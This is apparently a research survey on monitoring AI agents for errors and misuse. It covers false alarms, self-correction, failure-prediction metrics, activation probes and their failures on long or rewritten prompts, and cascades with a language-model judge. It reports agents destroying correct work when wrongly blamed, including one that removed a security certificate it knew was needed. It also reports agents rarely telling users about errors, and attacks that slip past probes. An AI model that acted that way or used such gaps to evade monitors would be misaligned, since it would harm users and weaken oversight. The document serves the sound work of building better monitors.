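The rule also applies to flagged cases alone, where $p$ is the share of alarms that are genuine and so depends on the monitor's accuracy. In the earlier example of a thousand commands, fewer than one alarm in sixty was genuine, so a warning would have to be more than 60 times as likely to correct a wrong command as to ruin a right one.

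### The damage from a false alarm

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a problem. The agent could never access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one case, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol noted that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

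These accusations came from people and from files in the agent's workspace, not from monitors. Some also carried a manager's authority, which increased the damage, so a neutral warning from a monitor might do less harm. But the agents often gave in despite having good evidence for their work, so access to the right information isn't enough to make an agent ignore false alarms.

### Self-correction without feedback

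The simplest warning is a request to check the answer again, with no information about whether it is wrong. Several early studies reported that models improved their answers this way. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on using an answer key to stop the revision once the answer was right. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two.

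Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, applies the same accounting as the rule for warnings to explain why revision is risky for a strong model. For revision to raise accuracy from a starting point of 75%, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be more than 3 times the share of right answers it spoils. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as large. GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and only nine errors to correct. The first round of revision left it with eight fewer right answers, so it must have spoiled at least eight. When the answer key was used to protect the right answers, GPT-4 corrected four of the nine errors.

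Reitich also shows that the two rates depend heavily on the exact procedure. On 500 arithmetic problems, reading a solution by Mistral lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy from 84% to 67%, while reading a solution by Llama 3.2 raised Mistral's from 35% to 85%. Results from a pilot with one pairing would therefore be a poor guide to the other.

Newer models can still become less accurate when they revise their answers without help. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on three kinds of task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B made one of the largest gains, from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. The same model solved 46% of the harder MATH-500 problems in Yuan and colleagues'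 probe experiments, so the initial 17.4% may be due to the prompt or answer format.

Zhang also trained gates that decide from the first answer whether to revise it. On reading comprehension, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with a gate. On causal reasoning, a gate kept Qwen3-Coder at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have given 83.7%. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm that every gate had been chosen without using its test data.

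Spoiling a success may also matter more than rescuing a failure. If a spoiled success counts $\lambda$ times as much as a rescued failure, the threshold for warnings becomes $\lambda d/(r+\lambda d)$. With $\lambda = 3$, the ALFWorld threshold rises from 0.82 to 0.93. The agent's failure rate of 0.89 is below this threshold, so warnings would do more harm than good under this weighting.

### Training models to correct themselves

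Training might help models that repair errors poorly. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) traces such training from SCoRe in 2024 to S²R and ReVISE in 2025, and credits reinforcement learning with making self-correction usable, rather than imitation of worked examples. Imitation can still help, though, since Tsui reduced Llama's blind spot by training it on reasoning models' examples. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) finds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 improve consistently through repeated revision, but gain less in longer chains of corrections.

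Training can make a model correct itself too often. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some methods made models correct themselves frequently without improving their accuracy. A model therefore also has to learn when not to change its answer.

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, trained agents on tasks with tools. They first measured how often an untrained Qwen3 8B recovered by itself. It made errors in 84% of its runs, and in only 14% of those runs did it correct all of them. The training then has four steps:

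1. The agent attempts each task several times. The system looks for points where similar attempts led to different outcomes, or where an attempt went round in a loop.
2. The system restores the environment to a point after the questionable actions, and a stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider.
3. The agent continues from there with the hint. Its new actions earn credit equal to the new run's reward minus the original run's, after scaling.
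4. The system removes the hint from the text before updating the model, so that the agent learns to recover without one.

This training raised the average score on two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning. About half of the 4-point advantage came from a better way of crediting individual actions, and the rest from the recovery runs. The share of faulty runs in which the agent corrected every error was only 2.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training improved recovery, but the agents still leave most of their errors uncorrected.

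### Choosing a response to an alarm

An agent or its harness can respond to an alarm in several ways, and the best choice depends on what the action has already changed.

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The error message is clear and the failed action changed nothing | Repeating the error or the action |
| Roll back | The harness can restore everything the action changed | Losing good work |
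| Slow down | A quick check can provide new information | Delay for little gain |
| Choose among finished attempts | The agent can repeat the task without lasting effects | Several times the computation |
| Stop | The next action is irreversible | Leaving good work unfinished |
| Ask a person | The agent lacks a fact or permission | Delay and too many questions |

Retrying works best on errors that produce an error message. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes within a few rounds, but errors in the program's logic persisted. If a payment request gets no reply, the payment may still have gone through, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a blind retry could result in a second payment. The agent should first check the payment's status with the payment service.

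Seeing a failed action can also make an agent more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models never wrote a certain faulty tool call before seeing it fail, but afterward they repeated it exactly on 19% of items. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content.

Rolling back can remove the faulty call from the transcript and undo its effects. The agent might then make the same mistake again, so *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the environment and the agent's context but keeps a memory of the failed attempts. Given the copying effect, that memory should probably describe the failure without quoting the call. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) adds that rolling back helps only if it can remove the obstacle. For example, it won't supply a missing password. A harness also can't roll back an email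 or a payment, and an agent that returns to a point before a payment may pay again with a slightly different request.

Slowing down gives an agent more time but not necessarily more information. People slow down after errors, but this doesn't reliably make them more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that reasoning models spent 17 to 48% of their tokens checking their work after reaching a first answer, but improved their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5%. They also checked easy problems more than hard ones. A pause is more likely to help if the agent uses it to look something up, such as the contents of a folder it is about to delete.

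Choosing among finished attempts avoids interrupting a good run. For each of the three agents on HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two attempts would have added 7 to 11 points, more than perfectly targeted interventions added. Real selection methods achieve only part of that gain. Huang and colleagues compared two methods on school mathematics problems, using nine answers for each. A majority vote was right on 88.2% of the problems, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines selection with self-correction by having the model revise each attempt before the vote. Choosing among attempts requires isolated copies of the environment or tasks without lasting effects, because an agent can't send three versions of an email and then choose the best.

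An irreversible action can't be repaired afterward, so the harness has to stop it in advance. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs step by step. For nine errors, they could pinpoint when repair became impossible, and in all nine it was the moment the agent took the erroneous action.

Stopping can also limit the harm from false alarms. Mao and colleagues tested a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. In two models, the gate reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written instruction to require new evidence before undoing verified work lowered it to 13.2%. All the accusations in these tests were false, so the results don't show how often either measure would block a justified repair.

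Asking a person makes sense when the agent can't resolve the problem alone, but it takes time. When GPT-6.1-sol had a repair plan with an instruction to ask first, its complete recoveries on customer-service tasks took a median of 15 calls to the model, versus 11 without a plan. Agents also can't be relied on to report errors themselves. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of these runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%, even when it had the error's location. For most models, the harness would have to alert the user directly.

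## Can a monitor tell that this particular run is failing?

In the first few steps of a run, most monitors do little better than chance at predicting failure. Developers often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94 for predicting whether an agent will fail, but a monitor can reach that range by detecting which tasks are hard, without any information about how the current attempt is going. A monitor that ranks runs well by their risk of failure can still raise too many false alarms, because a long run gives it many chances to do so.

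### A predictor that ignores the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first problem with two software issues from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each issue ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor could give every run of the easy issue a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard one 0.9, matching the two failure rates, without using any information from the runs themselves.

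AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. Here there are ten of each, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard issue | Easy issue | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| Hard issue | Hard issue | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy issue | Easy issue | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy issue | Hard issue | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each issue, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. An operator could use these scores to decide which issue needs a stronger model or a human reviewer, but not to decide whether to stop a particular attempt at the hard issue, because all ten attempts have the same score.

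In general, the AUROC over all runs is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different tasks}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts by the same model at the same task. It is 18% in the Django example but never exceeds 0.07% in the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, so nearly all of the overall AUROC there comes from comparing runs on different tasks or, in some collections, runs by different models. A monitor can do well on those pairs by using information about the task, the run or both, and we can't tell which from the overall AUROC. If each task has only one attempt, as in many studies of probes, there are no same-task pairs and $w$ is zero.

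### Comparing attempts at the same task

To separate the two kinds of information, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gathered about 164,000 recorded runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Most are coding tasks. One collection holds 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, another holds 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, and a smaller one covers 17 models in ten domains. In the fourth, two open models each attempted 500 software issues ten times. Because these models are open, the runs could be replayed to record their activations.

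The table shows results for the Llama models. The difficulty score is the model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task. The other predictors use features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions. A turn is one reply by the agent.

| Predictor | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score, no information about the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
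| Run so far, after 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| After 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| After 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the same-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the overall AUROC was about 0.66.

Difficulty alone can give a predictor a score of 0.945, but that score relies on the outcomes of other attempts, which nobody has for a new task. A predictor that used only the issue's text and the software project's name reached about 0.60. We therefore can't conclude that published monitors owe all of their performance to difficulty, but there is direct evidence that one of them, EarlyEval, relies heavily on it. EarlyEval is a released system for predicting outcomes early. Before the agent had done anything, it reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen3-Coder runs. Its same-task AUROC was between 0.49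 and 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

Activation probes did no better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token after one, three, five and ten turns, using four layers of the model. The average same-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models, and the best single result was 0.55. The probes themselves worked, scoring 1.0 when the researchers planted a feature that gave away the outcome. The activations also identified the software project almost perfectly, and that kind of information helps to predict difficulty. For one model, the data ruled out a same-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal. A probe that reads more than one token might also find a signal that these missed.

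Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in mathematics. A small reasoning model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe that used the activations after only four tokens of reasoning had an overall AUROC of 0.85, close to a published result. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.50, which is chance level. Its overall score also fell almost to chance within the next few dozen tokens, which suggests that it had been detecting traces of the question that fade as the model writes.

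Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. A probe trained separately for each problem reached 0.78 to 0.92 on three of the 22 problems. The model rarely got these three wrong. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had sometimes answered without reasoning. Kirin's probe also detected such information early in attempts at logic puzzles. An early signal can therefore exist, but it depends heavily on the model and the task, and an overall AUROC is not evidence of it.

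### Later steps and weaker agents

The signal gets stronger as the run goes on. Part of the growth in the table above could come from short runs dropping out, because a run that ends after eight turns can't be scored at the tenth. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 63,657 Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns. The same-task AUROC still rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

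Failures of weaker agents are easier to predict. Across the 17 models in the smaller collection, the same-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are rough, because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. But the Llama models show the same trend after ten turns, with 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter one. This may be because weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that has already failed, while a strong agent's failed run looks much like a successful one until the final tests. If so, results on small models will overstate how well a monitor would work on a large one.

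Some evaluations make early prediction look easier than it is by checking each run at a fixed fraction of its length, such as 25%. A working monitor can't do this, because the final length is unknown until the run ends. The choice of checkpoint also leaks information about the outcome, since failed and successful runs tend to differ in length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata, a published monitor that summarises runs as sequences of states, and measured an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of the run.

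Existing monitors may score poorly even when runs contain evidence of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents and finds that in most of them, the record already contained the evidence needed to stop the failure. In a third of the runs, an agent noticed a problem, but the response never removed the fault. The annotators knew that every run had failed, so the evidence may have looked clearer to them than it would to a monitor that must also avoid flagging successful runs. Still, checking an agent's beliefs against its files or test results might find errors that a general impression of the run would miss.

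### When does stopping a run pay?

Stopping a bad run frees its remaining tokens for another task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor must be for this to help. They used the token counts and outcomes of recorded runs to simulate an agent with a fixed token budget for 250 software issues. Their best policies chose the next issue by its estimated chance of success per token, based partly on how another model had done. They then added artificial monitors of known accuracy that could stop a run after five turns.

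With a budget of 10 million tokens, the monitor increased the number of solved issues only if its same-task AUROC was at least about 0.84. With 5 million, it needed about 0.93. The early monitors in the study reached 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens.

The thresholds are probably so high because an agent that mostly chooses issues it is likely to solve has few failing runs to stop and many good ones to interrupt by mistake. They would be lower for an agent that has to attempt every task it receives. The thresholds also come from replayed runs, and the simulated agent knew each issue's average token use in advance, which a real agent would have to estimate.

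Difficulty scores worked much better for choosing which tasks to attempt. With 2 million tokens, the stronger of the two open models solved 162 issues when it chose them by expected success, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. Difficulty scores can also help testers find failures. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a language model rated the difficulty of tasks so that testers could run the hardest first. Running a fifth of the tasks from a coding benchmark this way found a median of 53 failures, compared with 27.4 for a random selection.

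### How false alarms add up

The second problem arises even if the monitor's score does carry information about the run. An agent's monitor may check every step, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt a good run. Let $p$ be the false-alarm rate of a single check. The check stays silent on a correct step with probability $1-p$. If the checks are independent, all $n$ of them stay silent with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

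$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5%, this gives a false-alarm probability of 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. An error-free run with 50 steps would trigger an alarm 92% of the time. Keeping the rate for a ten-step run at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5% per check.

Checks within a run usually aren't independent, because a run that looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, ten checks could flag anywhere from 5% of good runs, if they all flag the same ones, to 50%, if each flags different ones. Developers therefore can't calculate how often a monitor will interrupt good runs from the rate per check alone, and have to measure it on complete runs.

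*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to limit false alarms over a whole run. This method records the monitor's highest score in each successful run, then sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these maximum scores exceeds it. Each run contributes one maximum whether it has five steps or 50, so the threshold already accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm in longer runs. The full method also combines the scores from successive steps into a measure of how much more typical the sequence is of failed runs than of successful ones. On one data set, it kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The gain is modest, since skipping a fifth of the runs at random would have kept about 80% of the accuracy.

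The more elaborate statistics may not be necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with a single threshold on the raw score, set to limit false alarms over the whole output. On mathematics problems, the simple threshold stayed within its false-alarm limit and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The more complex method flagged them later, but detected somewhat more of them in some settings. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a separate process verifier caught over 90% of a small model's wrong solutions, while the model's own token probabilities caught around half.

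### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

A monitor can also rank cases well overall but fail at the threshold its operator needs. Suppose it scores every unsafe case above 90 of 100 safe cases but below the other ten. Its AUROC is 0.90. If the operator can accept only five false alarms, the threshold has to lie among those top ten safe cases, and the monitor catches none of the unsafe ones.

Gao found something close to this in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions that the agent should ignore. The probe used the activations of Qwen2.5 7B just after the agent received the tool result to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instructions. Gao ran each case ten times. A probe that averaged the activations had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. But at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least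 one attempt was unsafe, and at the 10% threshold it caught four.

Part of the collapse comes from how Gao counted false alarms. Gao counted one if any safe attempt at a case crossed the threshold, so the threshold had to be above the highest of as many as ten scores. That rule is reasonable for a system that retries its tasks but strict for an agent that makes a single attempt. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, a monitor that combined text and activations caught 2 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, and one that used text alone caught 5. The test also had 38 unsafe cases instead of the planned 40, and covered only one model and one kind of attack.

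Gao's main probe, chosen in advance, was a different one that read only the last token. It caught 2 of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and 20 at the 10% setting. At the 10% setting, it also raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt. That is 19%, so a threshold that stays within its false-alarm limit on one set of cases can exceed it on another.

Activations did help in two of Gao's four settings. In one, the monitor identified high-stakes prompts. In the other, it predicted, before Llama 3.2 3B began to answer, whether the model would refuse a request. In the refusal setting, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 61% to 72% and cut false alarms from 4.7% to 2.4%. The gain in detection was nearly as large on the 762 requests that were not in the training data. In both settings the monitor judges a prompt before the model answers, so it avoids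 the repeated checks of a long run.

### Why a threshold needs 59 error-free cases

An operator who promises at most 5% false alarms needs evidence from error-free cases. Suppose that the developer collects $n$ of them, independent of one another and typical of those the monitor will meet, and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The threshold is too low if more than 5% of all error-free cases would score above it. That can happen only if all $n$ cases in the sample came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of $0.95^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

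$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The developer therefore needs at least 59 cases. With fewer, no threshold meets the standard, however good the monitor is. A limit of 10% requires 29 cases, and a limit of 1% requires 299. Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten cases, because they resemble each other. If the developer has more cases than the minimum, they can lower the threshold a little and catch more errors.

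This happened in Gao's fourth setting, which used a web agent. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but only 23 independent error-free cases were available, too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor therefore raised no alarms. Reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would be accurate but misleading, because the monitor also caught no errors.

An agent that often fails may need many attempts to meet this requirement. If it succeeds in a fifth of its runs, collecting 299 successful ones takes about 1,500 attempts. Also, 59 cases can establish that false alarms are rare, but not that the monitor detects any failures.

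### Systems that stop bad runs early

Some systems do save computation by stopping runs. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to deal with task difficulty in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. Their monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. Part of its training uses pairs of runs on the same task, one successful and one failed, cut off at a similar stage. Because both runs have the same task difficulty, the monitor can't use difficulty to rank them. The monitor also learns to estimate how many of the task's failing tests the agent has fixed. It can't raise an alarm in the first 20 steps.

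Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on four agent models with 100 software issues. With the false-alarm rate for whole runs set to about 5%, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, compared with 10% to 12% for a rule based only on the number of steps. It caught 23% to 35% of the failing runs. For the model with the largest saving, it stopped about 10 runs out of every 100 that would have failed and 3 that would have succeeded.

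These savings are compatible with the high thresholds in the simulation because the goals differ. Wang and colleagues measure how many tokens an operator can save by giving up a few successes, whereas the simulation aims to solve the most tasks with a fixed number of tokens. Their monitor also starts later, when there is more to detect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried training on same-task pairs at early steps and reached only 0.53 after one turn and 0.55 after five, so this training isn't enough by itself.

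Wang and colleagues report no same-task AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the monitor's performance comes from identifying hard tasks. The monitor caught 31% of failures with its full input, 23% without the agent's recent steps, and 26% without the task description. It therefore uses information from the run, although the recent steps can also reveal that a task is hard.

Wang and colleagues also restarted the stopped runs, offering each new attempt the code changes from the old one, which the agent could inspect and discard. With a looser setting of 25% false alarms, this raised one agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 44% more tokens. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms gave only 66.8%, so most of the gain came from offering the old code changes. This also reduced the harm from false alarms. Only 9% of the good runs that the monitor had stopped ended in failure,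 compared with 28% when the agent restarted from scratch.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings from using activation probes on three small models in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. The system checks each run after each of its first six rounds. Because a good run has to pass every check, the researchers limit the total share of successful runs lost and search for the best way to divide that allowance among the rounds. One combination of model and task might have a strict first check, while another might have no check until the third round. While aiming to keep 90% of the successful runs, the system saved between 25% and 60% of the tokens. At a stricter target of 95%, probes saved 42% in one setting, compared with 10% for a monitor based on the agent's visible behaviour.

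Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks outside the training data, so the probes could not have memorised which tasks fail, but they could still have recognised that a new task was hard. The reported AUROCs, as high as 0.86 after the first round, compare runs across tasks. There is no figure for runs of the same task, although each task had four or eight attempts. This may not matter to an operator who only wants to save tokens. But if the probes mainly detect difficulty, a check before the run would save even more tokens, and the stopped runs that would have succeeded will mostly be on the hardest tasks, where the probes would flag a retry too.

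Even a good early-stopping system catches fewer failures when it has to warn earlier. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this trade-off from tests of a warning system in 24 combinations of benchmark and warning time.

### What an evaluation should report

Most of these problems are cheap to check for if the developer keeps the records of repeated attempts, including the failed ones. An evaluation of a monitor that is supposed to judge runs should include:

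- The AUROC for attempts by the same model at the same task, along with the number of tasks that had both outcomes. Ten attempts per task are better than two. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, two attempts include a success and a failure only 18% of the time, but ten do so 65% of the time.
- The score of a predictor that has only the task description. If every task has just one attempt, the improvement over this predictor is the best available evidence that the monitor uses the run.
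- Results at fixed steps, so that the monitor has only the information it would have in use.
- The false-alarm rate for whole runs, or for whole tasks if the agent retries, with the number of independent error-free cases behind the threshold. With too few cases, the report should say that no threshold could be certified.
- The share of failures caught at that threshold, on tasks that played no part in choosing it.
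- The number of tasks solved and tokens used, compared with simpler ways to spend the same budget, such as a limit on steps or a better choice of tasks. Only a comparison of outcomes could reveal that Vasudev and colleagues' accurate critic made agents worse.

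## Do internal monitors keep working when the task or the model changes?

Internal monitors often become unreliable when the task or the model changes, usually without visible signs. Probes trained on short prompts have missed nearly every attack in long ones, and fine-tuning a model has made many of its existing probes much less accurate. Developers can fix many of these failures with little effort once they find them. Most of the evidence comes from probes that detect harmful or sensitive text, so it is less certain how well monitors for agents' mistakes would work after such changes.

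### Why a probe doesn't transfer

A probe has one weight for each activation in the layer it reads. Two separately trained models may carry the same information in different activations, so weights fitted to one model may not work on the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B performed at chance level, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations per layer.

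A probe also depends on its training inputs, because it learns whatever separates the labels in those inputs. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on competition mathematics problems to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a model's solution, whether the model would solve the problem. For the same models, the average AUROC was 0.78 on new competition problems but 0.63 on school problems.

Their remedy replaces activations with distances. They run 300 example problems, called anchors, through each model. They then describe a new solution by the angle between its activations $u$ and the activations $v$ of each anchor:

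$$s(u,v)=\arccos\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

Every model, whatever its size, produces a list of 300 angles, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another's. When tested on the model they were trained on, these probes scored 0.82 on competition problems and 0.75 on school problems. When moved to a different model, they still scored 0.78 on competition problems. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they scored only 0.52. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe failed to detect. A developer without labelled examples from the new model could easily have missed this failure.

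### Short training prompts and long inputs

In January 2026 work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues found that input length alone can make a probe fail. They trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones made by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging fails on long prompts because the other tokens' scores outweigh the attack's. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the alarm threshold is 0. In a 50-token prompt, the average is (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2, which raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same attack goes undetected because the average is almost exactly −1.

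The MultiMax design takes the highest-scoring token instead of the average. It has several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adds up their maxima:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is a processed version of token $j$'s activations and $v_h$ holds the weights of head $h$. Length no longer dilutes the attack, but a single odd token among 900,000 harmless ones can now cause a false alarm. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens, then the highest of these averages:

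$$f=\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here, $v_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha_j$ is a learned measure of its relevance. With equal weights, the attack in the example scores 5, while a stray token scoring 5 among harmless neighbours gives (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Combined error |
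|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe (weighted average over the whole prompt) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

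The combined error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

The ten-token design missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

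### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade, in which a language model judges only the cases where the probe's score is inconclusive. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash alone, but passing on more prompts than the optimum raised the error again. A cascade could also outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and often overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

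According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe. But a cascade can't correct a probe that is confidently wrong. If the probe gives an attack a very low score because the prompt is long, the cascade never passes the attack to the language model.

These results show that probes are practical in a large commercial system, but not that they can catch an agent's mistakes. Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect misuse by users from the inputs alone, so they did not test whether a probe can flag a run partway through. The evidence that a request is harmful is usually in the request itself, but whether a deletion is a mistake may depend on the contents of a folder that the agent never listed.

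### Locating harm in time to act

Alfano and colleagues trained their probe directly on long agent runs. They split each run into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and a language model labelled the chunks by answering a series of policy questions. The training set had over a million labelled chunks. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation runs, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new runs. The best of three text monitors caught 72.7% at the same setting, but these monitors were general-purpose models called once per chunk, while the probe had specialised training.

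Labelling chunks instead of whole runs made a large difference in locating the harm. The table compares matched probes by AUROC at false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful help from the model | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| One per run | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

A probe trained on whole runs can detect that a run contains harm but still be poor at locating it. Many error probes are trained on the outcome of a whole attempt, which may be one reason they are bad at finding the step that caused the failure.

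Alfano and colleagues also compared the first alarm with the first harmful chunk in 2,828 harmful runs. The alarm came before that chunk in 10% of runs, within it in 56% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alarm. The probe could therefore have stopped at most about two-thirds of the runs before the first harmful chunk ended. An alarm within the chunk may still be too late, because a chunk can contain both the reasoning and the command, and the labels don't show whether the alarm came before the command.

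The false-alarm rate depended on the source of the runs. The threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless runs flagged 2.5% of synthetic ones, 6.9% of those from real deployments and 19.3% of those from one outside supplier, although the last figure is imprecise. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some a million tokens long. The probe, which was trained on long runs, caught 79% of the harmful requests when tested on single cybersecurity requests.

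### Halting the model or running alongside it

Timing also depends on the software that runs the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes while a model generates text. An inline probe makes the model wait for its result and can end the reply. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue, so the model doesn't have to wait, but the probe can only observe and report.

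Inline probes slow the model a little at every token they check. In Khatri's test with GPT-2 on a laptop, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to the roughly 47 milliseconds each token took. The share would be larger on a graphics processor, where the model runs much faster, but Khatri did not measure it. In vLLM, a program that serves many requests together, waiting for one probe can delay every request in the batch. Ending a reply in vLLM also takes at least one extra token.

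For asynchronous probes, the problem is instead that their queues can fill up. Khatri tested a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the full queue discarded data, the model kept its speed but the probe missed about half the activations. Making the model wait instead preserved all the activations but cut the model's speed by more than half.

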